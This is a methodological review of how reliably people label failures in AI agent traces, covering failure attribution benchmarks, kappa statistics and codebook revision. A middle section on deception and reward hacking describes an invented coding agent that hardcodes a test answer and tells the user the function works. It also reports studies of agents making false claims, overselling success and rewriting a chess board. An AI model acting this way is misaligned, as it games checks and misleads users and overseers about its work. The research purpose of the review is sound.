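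The three percentages imply that when one expert marked a step, a given other expert also marked it about 48% of the time. In more familiar terms, this is an F1 of 0.48, close to the 0.51 that Almaghout and colleagues found for overlapping error marks in translations. Kappa also depends on how many steps nobody marked, which can't be calculated from the percentages. It would be about 0.41 if the experts between them had marked a fifth of all steps, and about 0.33 if they had marked two-fifths.

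In and colleagues use the disagreement in their scoring, ranking the marked steps by how many experts marked each one. They have a model analyse each run three times to produce a second ranking, then compare the two using nDCG, a measure from web search that gives more credit for putting important items near the top. The measure divides each step's value by log₂(rank + 1), adds up the results, and divides that total by the total for a perfect ranking.

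Suppose three experts marked step 4, two marked step 9 and one marked step 2. If the steps are worth 3, 2 and 1 points, a perfect ranking totals 3/1 + 2/1.585 + 1/2 = 4.76. A model that ranks step 9 first, step 4 second and step 2 third totals 2/1 + 3/1.585 + 1/2 = 4.39, for a score of 4.39/4.76 = 0.92. If the model had to pick one step and only step 4 counted as correct, it would score 0 for picking step 9.

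When steps were valued this way and only the top five places counted, the best model scored 0.58 on runs by a hand-built system, compared with 0.24 for random guessing. On shorter runs by automatically assembled teams, the best score was 0.81, compared with 0.42 for random guessing. In and colleagues conclude that the earlier near-random results on Who&When came from assuming a single correct step, not from weakness in the models.

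### Did the single correct step cause the low scores?

The evidence doesn't support such a strong conclusion. A higher score can't be credited to any one change, because In and colleagues changed the models, runs, labels and scoring together. They could have isolated the effect of scoring by grading the same answers with both methods.

Newer models do much better on Who&When, even though it accepts only one step per run as correct. In the original study, GPT-4o read the whole log without knowing the right answer to the task, and found the labelled step in 14% of runs by automatically assembled teams and 4% of runs by the hand-built system. Random guessing would have found it in 19% and 4%. When Qi and colleagues gave seven newer models the whole log, again without the answer, they found the step in 29% to 47% of the automatically assembled teams' runs and 12% to 28% of the hand-built system's.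 The labels hadn't changed, so much of the earlier weakness must have been in the models or their prompts. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) leaves out the single-agent runs of a successor benchmark, Who&When Pro, because attribution on them is "nearly saturated". That benchmark also expects one step, so a single label can evidently work for some runs, perhaps those with one clear error.

In and colleagues have better support for their claim that scoring against a single label can count a reasonable answer as wrong. TraceElephant's annotators often disagreed about which step was the failure before they discussed it, so a model gets no credit for choosing a step that an expert also chose if the final label is different. This lowers scores, but nobody has measured by how much on Who&When, because its runs had only one independent label each.

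The human disagreement in MP-Bench is also weaker evidence than it appears. In and colleagues deliberately gave the experts no guiding perspective, and attribute the disagreement to different views of the right plan. But they also told the experts to mark every incorrect action, including every repetition of the same failure. A typical failed run has seven or eight errors, so an expert can easily overlook some, just as the professional translators missed many errors that they found on a second reading. The experts also had no shared rule for how inefficient or careless a step must be to count as incorrect. Overlooked errors, different standards and different plans all produce the same pattern of marks.

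The experts' written reasons could help separate these causes by showing whether an expert who didn't criticise a step had overlooked it or would have accepted it on reflection. In and colleagues instead used a language model to combine the reasons. They also found that models gave different answers across repeated attempts, and take this as further evidence that failures have several valid explanations, though a model that was guessing would also give inconsistent answers.

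### Why SymFail and MP-Bench differ so much

Pairs of annotators in SymFail chose the same node 81% of the time, while an expert's mark in MP-Bench had a 48% chance of matching another expert's. Most of this gap could come from the annotators being asked different questions. The town example shows how differently the four benchmarks would treat the same run.

| Benchmark | What annotators look for | Likely answer in the town example |
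|---|---|---|
| Who&When | The most serious mistake | The invented figure |
| TraceElephant | The point where failure became inevitable | The second agent's approval |
| SymFail | The earliest error that someone could act on | The invented figure, or the empty result that the agent didn't handle |
| MP-Bench | Every incorrect action | The figure and the approval, perhaps also the search query |

When annotators choose only one node, their disagreement about the others isn't recorded. Suppose three experts read a 30-step run and agree on the step that made it fail, but each also notices two small slips that the others miss. SymFail would record perfect agreement. MP-Bench would record seven marked steps, one marked by all three experts (14%) and six marked by only one expert (86%). That 14% is close to MP-Bench's actual figure for unanimous steps, even though these experts would give a developer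 the same advice about what to fix first.

Training probably matters too. SymFail's annotators practised with shared guidance on categories, evidence and the choice of node. Before hiring experts, In and colleagues tested their understanding and the quality of their annotations. But two competent people can still disagree about whether a step is poor or incorrect.

Annotators also seem to have fewer places to disagree in SymFail's runs. When Luan and colleagues replayed the runs up to the chosen node, they reused fewer than four recorded nodes on average. The runs in MP-Bench average 33 steps for the hand-built system and 8 for the automatically assembled teams. Two people choosing from a handful of early events will sometimes agree by chance, and the 81% isn't corrected for that.

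In TraceElephant, 176 of the 220 runs come from the same two systems and the same two collections of tasks as MP-Bench's. Its annotators had to choose one step and reached an alpha of 0.64, so the runs themselves probably don't prevent experts from agreeing on what mattered most. The traces also recorded what each agent had been shown, which may have helped the annotators agree. None of these studies tested the effect of the instructions directly by giving one group of annotators both sets on the same runs.

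### Would correcting the step have saved the run?

If a definition depends on what would have happened had a step been different, researchers can in principle test it by going back and changing that step. Results so far suggest that many failed runs have no step whose correction reliably saves them.

A failed run doesn't always fail the same way when it is repeated. When Luan and colleagues restarted the failed runs from the beginning, the same failure occurred in 68% of attempts. When they replayed the record up to the node that the reviewer had chosen and let the system continue from there, it occurred in 81%. Because a failure can disappear even when nothing is changed, a single successful rerun after changing a step doesn't prove that the step was to blame.

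They also tried correcting the failed runs. A program used rules based on the four categories to find suspicious nodes, then gave the agent guidance at the node it chose. This repaired 20% of the failures, compared with about 4% for corrections at a random node and 7% for up to three complete reruns. The location of a correction matters, but this result doesn't validate the human labels, because the program chose the nodes. In the remaining 80%, the program may have picked the wrong node or given poor guidance, or the run may have had more than one fatal problem.

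*Seeing the Whole Elephant* has a similar limitation. Its replay method changes a suspected step and checks only the next three steps, because many runs fail again later for reasons built into the system's design. This test can confirm that a step caused a local problem, but not that correcting it would have made the run succeed, which Who&When's definition requires.

### Agreement on the kind of failure

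In other studies, annotators label what went wrong in a run without having to identify the exact step. The agreement figures are mostly between 0.6 and 0.8, but conditions vary between studies.

In *The Collaboration Tax*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied pairs of models that each held half of the information needed to solve a puzzle. Four experts judged 100 conversations on whether the agents based their claims on stated facts, asked each other for missing facts, combined what they knew, and rechecked the answer. Fleiss' kappa ranged from 0.40 to 0.69 across these four yes/no questions. Short conversations about artificial puzzles should be easier to judge than long web tasks, so the lower end of that range suggests that a yes/no question isn't necessarily easy to answer.

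Medical experts did somewhat better in a study of AI systems that imitate a team of consulting doctors. *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (Zhu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) defines ten failures, such as deferring to an agent because of its assigned authority or suppressing a correct minority view. Two clinical experts labelled 360 logs, with an average kappa of 0.76 across the ten failures. In a later check of an automated auditor, three experts judged 400 cases, with an average kappa of 0.63. The auditor had flagged half of these cases and passed the other half, which should make kappa less sensitive to rare failures than in the first sample. The lower figure may come from different experts or harder cases. Quoting only the 0.76 would make the taxonomy seem more reliable than the two results together suggest.

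*From Assistant to Agent* (2026) examined agents that test computer systems for security weaknesses. Two of its authors labelled the same 60 runs, and could give each failure several root causes. Their average kappa across the categories was 0.71, with 88% raw agreement. But they recorded the causes in their own terms, and the team translated these into nine shared categories before calculating agreement. Two different descriptions of a failure could end up in the same category, so the figure partly reflects how the team merged the labels. The two labellers also helped to create the categories, so their agreement is weak evidence of how well outsiders would apply them.

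### The cost of reading a trace

Reading time limits how much of this disagreement anyone can measure. The MP-Bench experts spent an average of 31 minutes on each run by the hand-built system and 14 minutes on each of the shorter ones. Labelling all 289 runs three times took about 346 hours, or 72 minutes of expert time per run. In Who&When, only one person read most of the runs closely, so labelling took about 27 minutes per run but produced no independent agreement figure.

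At that pace, larger collections soon take too long to read. *Failure as a Process* (2026) studied 1,794 runs by coding agents, with more than 63,000 steps, or about 35 per run. At 31 minutes per run, one person would need over 900 hours to read them all once. The researchers instead had Claude Opus 4.6 draft the labels and cite supporting evidence. Two people then independently reviewed each failed run and finalised the labels. Cohen's kappa ranged from 0.78 to 0.94 for the main labels, higher than in most of the studies where people started without a draft. Some of that agreement may come from the reviewers deferring to the same draft, as with the translators who left false error marks in place. The study gives no agreement figure for runs labelled without a draft.

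*ReCast* (2026) leaves even less of the labeling to people. Three models independently named the step at fault in 1,496 failed runs. All the valid answers matched for 51% of the runs, and two of the three matched for another 23%. People reviewed only the remaining 26%. This saves a great deal of time, but people don't check the runs where all three models may have made the same mistake.

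## Can people reliably label deception, reward hacking and other behaviour that implies intent?

An annotator who marks a step as wrong only has to compare it with the evidence in the trace. An annotator who labels it "deception" is also claiming that the model stated the facts differently from how it represented them, or that it aimed to give someone a false belief. Labelling behaviour as sandbagging (underperforming on purpose) or scheming (covertly pursuing goals that the developers or users didn't intend) involves similar claims about the model. Reward hacking means exploiting a loophole in the scoring instead of doing the task, and annotators can define it with or without a claim about the model's aims.

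### One hardcoded answer

In an invented example, a user asks a coding agent for a function that counts the working days between two dates. The project's only test checks that the function returns 23 for July 2025. The agent writes a line that returns 23 for those dates, the test passes, and the agent tells the user that the function works. In its reasoning, the agent writes, "The weekend logic keeps failing, so I'll return the expected value."

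Anyone can read the special case in the code and run the function on August to see it fail. The trace also includes the agent's stated reasoning, and two people should have little trouble agreeing that it acknowledges the shortcut. But labellers have to infer whether the agent intended to deceive the user, and the note is consistent with several explanations. The agent may have been trying to make unfinished work look finished. It may also have treated passing the test as the whole task, or put in a stopgap and then produced its usual closing message.

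*Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) labels the act and the reasoning separately. It confirms a hack only if a detector finds one of three known tricks in the code, the ordinary test program passes the code, and a stricter program fails it. One trick ends the test program early with a success signal, before it can record a failure. All three conditions are needed because the code may contain a trick that never runs, and the stricter program may reject code for unrelated reasons. A model judge then labels the reasoning as acknowledging the trick, hiding it, or presenting it as legitimate. In one training setup, the reasoning got one of the last two labels in about 30% of the hacks by two of the models and nearly all of those by the other two. "Hiding" here mostly means that the reasoning doesn't mention the trick,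 and the training didn't reward concealment, so the label is weaker evidence of intent than the word suggests.

This criterion would miss the working-days function, because the stricter program uses the same test inputs as the ordinary one, so a hardcoded 23 passes both. Hu and colleagues note that most of what two of their models got past the stricter program was hardcoded answers. Their label should be easy to reproduce, but it covers less than most people mean by reward hacking.

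Judging intent requires knowing what the agent would have done in other circumstances, which an annotator can't test with a single trace. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* gives the example of a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden. The dog may have learned only that whining opens the door. If it whines the same way when its owner is plainly sceptical, that suggests a conditioned habit rather than an attempt to change the owner's mind. A researcher could similarly rerun the coding task after telling the agent that the user will read every line. If the agent hardcodes answers only when nobody is likely to look, the case for intent is much stronger.

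### 247 annotators and an automatic scorer

Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Inter-Agent Influence*, had one agent try to win another's approval or agreement, such as approval of code with a security flaw. They told the first agent to persuade, deceive or coerce the second in some runs, and gave it no such instruction in others. A language model scored the transcripts. To check its scores, the researchers recruited 247 people through Prolific, an online platform for paid studies. These annotators rated 300 transcripts, but only 53 of those received ratings from two different people.

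The annotators first read only the conversation and answered up to four yes/no questions, using notes on what counted as a yes. They then saw the scorer's findings, each a quoted statement with a label such as "false assertion", and judged whether each label was correct.

| What annotators judged | Two people agreed | Kappa between people | Person and scorer agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the agent go beyond neutral presentation? | 58% | 0.17 | 75% |
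| Did it express a threat? | 77% | 0.39 | 82% |
| Did it decline an instruction from its own side? | 66% | 0.08 | 70% |
| Did it offer to change the proposal? | 72% | 0.09 | 73% |
| All four questions | 68% | 0.27 | 75% |
| Is the scorer's finding correct? | 76% | 0.14 | 81% |

Agreement was highest for threats, which require a stated or implied consequence, and low for persuasion, where annotators must decide when presenting a proposal becomes advocacy. Because so few transcripts were double-rated, this order could be partly due to chance. The approximate 95% interval runs from 0.09 to 0.69 for threats and from −0.09 to 0.43 for persuasion. The interval for all four questions together, 0.12 to 0.42, is too narrow because it treats several answers about the same transcript as independent.

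The rare-category problem affects the kappa of 0.14 for the scorer's findings, because annotators accepted most of them. For findings about false claims, pairs agreed 77% of the time but kappa was 0.01. Those figures imply that each person rejected about 13% of the 108 findings, and that the two people both accepted about 80, both rejected about two and disagreed on about 25. Knowing which findings one person rejected was therefore almost no help in predicting which ones the other would reject. For findings about an agent's own admissions, agreement was 81% and kappa was −0.04.

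Uneven labels explain less of the low agreement on the first four questions, where people answered yes about a third of the time. When one person said yes, the other agreed only about half the time. The acceptance rates in the second part are also hard to interpret, because annotators could see the scorer's label before they judged it and some may have deferred to it.

People agreed more often with the automated scorer (75%) than with one another (68%), which can happen if each person makes a fair number of independent mistakes and the scorer makes fewer. By the equation that links agreement to accuracy, these figures imply that each person was right about 80% of the time and the scorer about 92%. The scorer should then match 87% of the answers on which two people agree, which is close to the actual figure of 84%. But "right" here means right according to the scorer's rubric, which the annotators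 also had, so the calculation can't show whether the rubric captures persuasion or refusal well.

Smith and colleagues read 48 of the disagreements with the scorer, giving priority to findings that both annotators had rejected. Twelve were clear scorer errors. In half of those, the scorer recorded a refusal because the agent turned down a request from the other agent, which the rubric excludes. Nearly all of the other 36 came from ambiguity in the rubric about how to classify conduct, and did not involve the agent's motive. For instance, the scorer counted an offer to change the proposal at any point in the conversation, while annotators counted only offers made before the other agent rejected the proposal.

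### Asking the agent whether it lied

This study labels a claim false if the scenario's documents contradict it, regardless of the agent's intent. For evidence of intent, Smith and colleagues asked each agent after the run whether it had said anything it believed to be false at the time. They suggest treating the number of false claims the agent acknowledges as a lower bound on deliberate deception, and the number of remaining false claims as an upper bound on hallucination.

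Agents told to persuade without making anything up still made a false claim in 57% of the transcripts from the three approval scenarios. They acknowledged making false statements in about a third of those. Someone who labels every false claim as deception would therefore report roughly three times as much deception as someone who requires an admission.

However, models differ in how readily they admit to deception. Among agents told to deceive, Claude Sonnet 4.6 acknowledged its false claims 18% of the time and a preview version of Gemini 3.1 Pro did so 100% of the time. Requiring an admission before labelling a claim as deceptive would therefore make the less candid model look more honest. Admissions may also be inaccurate, since a model may describe an earlier mistake as a lie. In 2,768 transcripts, an agent acknowledged a false statement although the scorer had flagged none. A second check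 found no verifiable falsehood in 1,973 of these.

### Two studies with high agreement

*SWE-DeceptionBench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests models on two kinds of software task. In "active" scenarios, the user demands something impossible, such as proof from a few tests that a system has no defects. The model writes its reasoning in one field and its answer in another. If the reasoning identifies the problem but the answer presents the goal as achievable, the label is "deceptive". If the reasoning never identifies the problem and the answer is wrong, the label is "hallucination or capability failure". In "passive" scenarios, the user openly asks for help misleading someone, and the annotator decides whether the model helped.

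*Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (Biddulph and Carroll, 2026) defines hacking separately for each of three tasks. In one task, a multiple-choice question comes with a hint pointing to a wrong answer, and choosing that answer counts as a hack. Annotators also labelled "verbalisation", meaning that the model's instructions or reasoning unambiguously mention the hack.

| | Smith and colleagues | Liu and colleagues | Biddulph and Carroll |
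|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators | 247 online workers | Two researchers | Two annotators |
| Labelled twice | 53 transcripts | 50 active and 50 passive responses | 120 labels |
| Raw agreement | 68% and 76% | 92% and 90% | 93% |
| Kappa | 0.27 and 0.14 | Not reported | 0.85 |

If the responses Liu and colleagues sampled had the same mix of labels as their whole benchmark, the missing kappas would be about 0.84 and 0.78. With 50 responses each, the intervals would be wide, roughly 0.69 to 0.99 and 0.60 to 0.96, but small samples can't explain the whole gap between these results and the 0.27 among online workers.

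How reliably people can label these behaviours probably depends a great deal on the criteria. In the passive scenarios, the user has already stated the deceptive purpose, so labellers don't have to infer it. A short program could detect whether a model chose the hinted answer. Two readers can label verbalisation by checking what the text expresses, without deciding whether the model had that intention. The active scenarios come closest to requiring a judgement about what the model knows, but labellers still rely on a written sign of that knowledge.

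Working conditions also differed. The online workers read conversations that took 10 to 40 minutes to annotate. They produced 353 ratings, about 1.4 each, so few had much practice. The two researchers each labelled 100 single responses using criteria from their own project. Nobody has varied these conditions one at a time for labels of this kind, so it is unknown how much each contributes to the gap.

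Annotators can also agree that a response fits a narrow rule without settling whether the model was deceptive. In one active scenario, a user demanded that GPT-5.5 guarantee zero defects. The model defined a "zero-defect launch" as one with no open blocking defects within the current test scope, and concluded that the release qualified. Liu and colleagues call this deception because the model changed the standard without clearly saying so. A software tester might agree that the response fits the written rule, but see it as a clumsy attempt to turn an impossible demand into a usable one.

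### Does the language go beyond the evidence?

Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, argue that research on AI scheming repeats the mistakes of attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. The ape researchers collected impressive anecdotes, such as a chimpanzee signing "water bird" on seeing a swan. The field collapsed after the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded every interaction with his own chimpanzee and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting its signs. A second observer who shared the trainers' hopes might well have agreed with their interpretations, so a high kappa wouldn't have ruled out this problem.

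Summerfield and colleagues, who work at the UK AI Security Institute, object to research on scheming that relies on anecdotes, leaves out control conditions, lacks a clear theory of what would count as scheming, or describes results in terms of beliefs and desires that the experiments didn't establish. They don't claim that scheming is impossible or even unlikely in future models. A study of models playing chess against a strong program illustrates the problem of assuming intent. OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the board in 74% of games, and the critics accept that as hacking. But the study's definition of hacking also covered moves that were merely unexpected, on the grounds that the model might be trying to confuse its opponent, even though a bad player also makes unexpected moves.

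The critics would reserve "deception" for cases where an agent misleads another while privately keeping an accurate representation of the facts. The note about weekend logic in the working-days example is some evidence of this. Many researchers would call written reasoning decisive, but the critics regard it as suggestive because it may only partly reflect the process that produced the answer. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* is more accepting of such labels for current models, and treats an explicit statement of intent to deceive as generally unambiguous. Its main concern is that annotators who rely on written reasoning alone will label as harmless every deception that the reasoning doesn't mention.

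Another objection is that the critics set up a false choice, because a model can follow instructions and scheme at the same time. The critics answer that a model that misbehaves only on request is much less worrying, and that "scheming" is then the wrong word. That seems right for scheming but less so for deception, since an employee who lies on a manager's orders is still lying. Role-play is harder to judge. In one test, the prompt casts the model as a secret service agent who must hide a security breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied with stage directions about its rigid posture before insisting that everything was secure. Under the test's rules, the reply would count as dishonest, but the model may have been writing fiction for a user who knew it was fiction.

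Some researchers would accept weaker evidence of scheming because failing to detect it could be catastrophic. Summerfield and colleagues reply that letting the stakes influence the assessment of evidence encourages groupthink. A developer can respect both concerns by investigating or stopping an agent on slight suspicion without recording the case as confirmed deception.

Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), in *Scheming in the wild*, accept many of the same limitations, so they look outside the laboratory. From more than 183,000 transcripts that users had shared on X, they identified 698 incidents between October 2025 and March 2026. They call behaviour "scheming" only if it is both misaligned and covert, and "scheming-related" if, for example, only one of these applies. If the coding agent had told the user about its special case for July, its behaviour could at most have been scheming-related.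 The 698 incidents include both groups, so not all of them are scheming. The objection to contrived scenarios doesn't apply to real incidents, but people post the exchanges that strike them as sinister, and often accuse the model of lying in the same post.

### Writing down the decision

A 2026 project on misconduct in 8,600 real coding-agent sessions built much of this caution into the instructions for its model judge. For "overselling success", the judge lists what the agent told the user, looks for the evidence in the trace, and checks whether the evidence contradicts a claim or the agent reported a check it never made. It then rules out accurate reports, clearly labelled estimates and gaps that the agent disclosed. The judge decides whether a reasonable user would be misled when the agent had the true information available, so it doesn't have to decide whether the agent lied on purpose.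 In the working-days example, "the function works" would count as overselling even if the agent had written no reasoning, while "the test passes" would be acceptable.

The judge considers intent only when deciding whether a case is severe. A case can be severe because the agent's reasoning records that a claim is false, or because the consequences are serious. The rules excuse an honest misreading of a log but not an invented result, even if the trace doesn't show what the agent believed.

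The judge also sets a "tough call" flag when the arguments for and against the behaviour are about equally strong, so that repeated judgements would split roughly in half, or when it reverses its view partway through. It isn't enough that a stricter reader might disagree. In one example, an agent listed a menu link under "Verified working" although it couldn't see the page, which was behind a login. The agent had written the link itself and the software had deployed successfully, so the claim had some basis. The project labels this as overselling, but a tough call.

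Such a flag lets a team report how common a behaviour is with and without the borderline cases. Smith and colleagues gave their annotators an optional notes box for close calls, but a hesitant yes counts the same as a confident one in their kappas. The flag is only the judge's guess about which cases people would disagree about. The coding-agent team refined its rules using spot checks and a small set of transcripts it had labelled by hand, which tests whether the judge's labels match the team's own reading. If two people labelled the same sessions independently, their labels would show whether they disagree mainly on the cases the judge flags.

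## How much does the codebook change agreement?

The best-known evidence that a better codebook can greatly increase agreement comes from the MAST taxonomy, the source of SymFail's four categories. Three annotators' kappa was 0.24 when they first applied MAST to multi-agent runs, and rose to 0.92 after they rewrote its definitions.

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025) introduced a taxonomy of 14 failure modes, drawn from about 150 traces and grouped into system design issues, misalignment between agents, and problems with verification. Three annotators then tested the definitions on five new traces per round. Agreement was poor in the first round, so the annotators rewrote the definitions together. Kappa was then 0.92 in the second round and 0.84 in the third. The abstract reports a single kappa of 0.88, the mean of the last two rounds.

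Leaving out the first round is fair, since the team had replaced the definitions used in it. But the 0.88 covers ten traces, and a reader who sees it next to "150 traces" could easily assume it covers all 150.

Ten traces hold more information than it seems, because each one calls for many decisions. Suppose the annotators answer yes or no for every failure mode and say yes a quarter of the time. Each round then gives a pair of annotators 70 decisions to compare, and the three kappas correspond to roughly these numbers of disagreements:

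| Round | Kappa | Disagreements in 70 decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24 | 20 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.84 | 4 |

Disagreements fell from 20 to 2, then rose to 4, and an easier set of traces is unlikely to explain a change that large. The drop in agreement from 0.92 to 0.84 reflects about two decisions and is probably noise. Ten traces are far too few to test the definitions of individual failure modes. A mode that occurs in one run in ten has a 35% chance of appearing in none of them, which would leave its definition untested.

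The rounds also can't separate the effect of the new wording from the effect of the conversation that produced it. Each round used new traces, so the annotators couldn't repeat labels they remembered, but they could remember what they had agreed about similar cases, even if no one wrote it down.

### Annotators who didn't write the rules

*When F1 Is Not Enough* (Tai and Li, 2026) describes a case from political science that suggests agreement can depend heavily on understandings the coders share but haven't written down. Tom Hunter's codebook sorts politicians' statements about European Council summits into four categories: claiming credit, sharing credit, shifting blame and only describing. After several rounds of training and revision, the original coders reached an alpha of 0.78. Independent coders who worked from the published codebook reached about 0.43. These statements aren't model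 errors, and the second group may have differed in other ways. I would still expect some drop when new coders use a codebook that only its writers have tested, and SymFail's annotators did agree less on categories derived from MAST than the MAST team had.

*Why Agentic Workflows Fail*, a University of Birmingham study, came closer to testing the written rules. In its pilot, kappa was only about 0.3 to 0.4, largely because annotators interpreted the fine-grained categories differently and had no agreed way to handle borderline cases. The researchers revised the codebook, added boundary rules and froze both. For the final check, they brought in a second annotator, who practised on a separate set of failures and then labelled 150 failures from GitHub and 80 from published papers without seeing earlier labels.

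| Question | Options | Kappa, GitHub | Kappa, papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who or what was responsible? | 3 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| At which stage of the workflow? | 5 | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| Which capability failed? | 6 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| What type of failure was it? | 65 | 0.65 | 0.72 |

These figures are lower than MAST's 0.88 but probably a better guide to what a newcomer with some training would achieve. They don't isolate the effect of the boundary rules, because the researchers also changed the definitions and the templates for extracting evidence. The annotators also had an easier task than someone reading a whole trace. Each item was a fragment describing a single failure, so they didn't have to find the failures or decide how many there were.

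### How many categories, and how deep?

On the failures from papers, kappa was higher for the 65 types than for the five stages. But kappa understates the extra disagreement that comes with a long list, because chance agreement shrinks as options multiply. If the 150 GitHub failures had the same mix of labels as the full collection, the annotators would have agreed on responsibility about 85% of the time and on type about 69% of the time. They would have disagreed about type twice as often as about responsibility, although the kappas differ by only 0.06.

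Agreement may depend more on what the annotator has to infer than on the length of the list. A type such as "External API/Tool Failure" names something that a log can record, while the stage depends on where the defect began. *Better Understanding, Better Fixes?* (2026), a study of models that repair software, found a similar contrast. Two annotators using a single preliminary codebook had a kappa of 0.82 for hallucinations in the repair and 0.49 for hallucinations in the model's understanding. Both annotators can inspect the code of a repair, but identifying a misunderstanding usually takes more interpretation.

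The effect of a codebook's level of detail is easier to study when annotators apply broad and fine categories to the same runs. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) had three annotators label each of 200 failed debates between models with every category that applied. The average Jaccard overlap was 0.82 for the six broad categories and 0.73 for the finer categories within them. Two people who each chose six labels and had five in common would get an overlap close to 0.73.

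It is unclear how much the finer categories reduce agreement, because neither the 0.82 for the broad categories nor the 0.73 for the finer ones is corrected for chance. Two of the broad categories, failure to recover from a mistake and faulty consensus, each apply to more than 90% of the failed debates outside coding, according to the study's automatic labels. If people assigned the six broad categories at random, at the same rates as the automatic labels, their labels would still overlap by about 0.54. Chance overlap is presumably lower for the finer categories, so some of the gap may exist because the broad categories are easier to match by guessing.

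Categories can also be better or worse at the same level of detail. *Revisiting Classification Taxonomy for Grammatical Errors* (Zou, Ye and colleagues, 2025) has the most useful comparison, although the errors came from people learning English. Three linguistics postgraduates applied four taxonomies to the same dataset, and their average kappa ranged from 0.63 to 0.80 across the taxonomies. The taxonomy with the lowest agreement had one category for a missing "be" in the predicate and another for a missing "be" before an adjective or noun, so "My sisters very pretty" fits both. It had no category for spelling or punctuation, and 84% of the errors ended up in "Other".

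Agreement depended about as much on the choice of annotators as on the choice of taxonomy. The same pair of annotators agreed least under all four taxonomies, and within a single taxonomy the agreement scores of the best and worst pairs differed by up to 0.18.

### Hand-made and induced categories

A team can write its categories in advance or derive them from the traces. Cemri, Cojocaru and colleagues (2026), in *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them*, compared the two approaches on 117 traces from TRAIL, which human experts had labelled with 20 hand-made categories. An automated procedure derived 29 new categories from the traces. A panel of four language models then labelled the traces with each set of categories, and the researchers compared the results with the experts' labels. Kappa was 0.52 for the hand-made categories and 0.68 for the derived ones.

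Both figures come from model annotators, so they don't show that people would agree more with induced categories. The comparison also covers only three broad areas: reasoning, planning and system failures. Induced categories may help a model choose the right area because they are more specific and so easier to recognise. For example, six of them, including misreading an image and extracting the wrong piece of text, correspond to TRAIL's single "Tool Output Misinterpretation".

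The advantage may depend on how the researchers combined the models' answers. They counted an area if any of the four models marked it. When at least two had to mark it, the kappa for the induced categories fell from 0.68 to 0.50.

### Rewriting a vague category

"Other" is often the vaguest category in a codebook. Tai and Li examined a codebook for news reports of political violence in Pakistan that defined "Other" as events that were "not easily categorized" or didn't fit elsewhere. They revised the category to cover only events that fall outside every specific category and events where the report gives too little information about the attacker and the target to support one. They also added a rule that a body with bullet wounds counts as an assassination only if the report indicates that someone deliberately singled out the victim.

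Tai and Li tested the changes with a language model on reports they hadn't used for the revision. The model's F1 against the existing human labels rose from 0.43 to 0.54 for "Other". They hadn't changed the definition of riots, but F1 for that category also rose, from 0.73 to 0.77, probably because the model had been putting some riots under "Other".

Revising a codebook to help one annotator can make another less accurate. Tai and Li revised the codebook for summit statements based on the mistakes of a second model, Gemma. The revision raised Gemma's F1 for shared credit by 0.044 but lowered the first model's by 0.029. A team should therefore test new wording on the people or models that will use it. The effort seems worthwhile because, in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, explicit classification rules improved agreement between models and people more than prompting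 techniques such as assigning the model a role did.

*Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) offers a way to find rules missing from a codebook. A model reads the cases on which several models disagreed, describes what makes each label hard to apply, and writes six general questions per label for experts to answer. The answers become codebook rules, so one answer can settle many similar cases.

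The same kind of revision can be tried on Tom's complaint about the town's population. Suppose his codebook defines a missing check like this:

> The agent did not verify its answer properly.

Mara and Tom could argue about "properly" indefinitely. A stricter version might read:

> Mark this if the answer is wrong or unsupported, the agents had a way to test it during the run, and none of them ran a test that could have exposed the problem. An approval without a test does not count. If the trace does not show whether a test took place, mark "cannot tell".

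Here are both versions applied to three invented cases.

| Case | Vague version | Rewritten version |
|---|---|---|
| A search finds no population figure, the agent invents one, and a second agent approves it without looking anything up | Mara: no, a second agent reviewed it. Tom: yes | Both: yes |
| A coding agent hardcodes the answer for July, runs the only test, which covers July, and reports that the function works | Mara: no, it ran the test. Tom: yes | Both: yes, because running August would have exposed the fault |
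| An agent copies a museum's closing time from its official website, which is out of date | Mara: no, the source was official. Tom: yes | Both: yes, because the agent could have opened a second source |

Agreement rises from none of the three cases to all three. The first two labels seem right, but the third is doubtful because few people would expect an agent to double-check a museum's own website. If the team added that an official source needs no further check, Mara and Tom would agree on "no" instead. Both rules produce perfect agreement on these cases, so the team can't use kappa to choose between them.

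### Worked examples

Examples are a standard part of codebooks, but there is little direct evidence of how much they help. Beesetty's model judge agreed with people much more once it had their instructions, which included an example, but those instructions also differed from its earlier ones in other ways.

An example can also conflict with a definition. The codebook for summit statements allowed coders to find credit in statements about the future, but one clarification gave statements that Europe "must" or "should" do something as examples of description. A statement that credited a particular government with a future action could therefore fit two categories. Tai and Li changed the clarification so that a "must" or "should" statement is descriptive only if it credits no specific actor. The model's F1 for shared credit rose from 0.59 to 0.65 on new statements, while its F1 for description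 fell from 0.62 to 0.61.

This suggests choosing examples from near the boundary and checking each against the definition. For the missing check, the museum example is more useful than an agent that checks nothing, because it requires the team to say what they expect.

### One label, several labels or "cannot tell"

Annotators using the Birmingham codebook choose one primary stage and one primary capability per failure, even if others contributed. Pitre and colleagues let annotators choose every label that applied, since a debate may begin with misused evidence and end in premature agreement. Annotators then don't have to agree on which problem is primary, but they do have to decide when a problem is serious enough to record. That threshold matters because an automatic labeller that wasn't given the outcomes found at least one error in 91% of a sample of successful debates.

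A codebook that allows multiple labels still needs rules for when each one applies. In the taxonomy of Pitre and colleagues, a group that drifts away from an answer may have a consensus problem if the majority keeps changing, or a recovery problem if the group abandons a correction it had already received. Annotators have to judge how the drift affected the debate, and the same messages can support both labels.

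In Beesetty's study, counting "Unclear" as a separate label lowered human agreement from 0.66 to about 0.48. A team that offers this option should report agreement both with and without counting it as a label. No study here tested the option by giving it to some annotators and withholding it from others.

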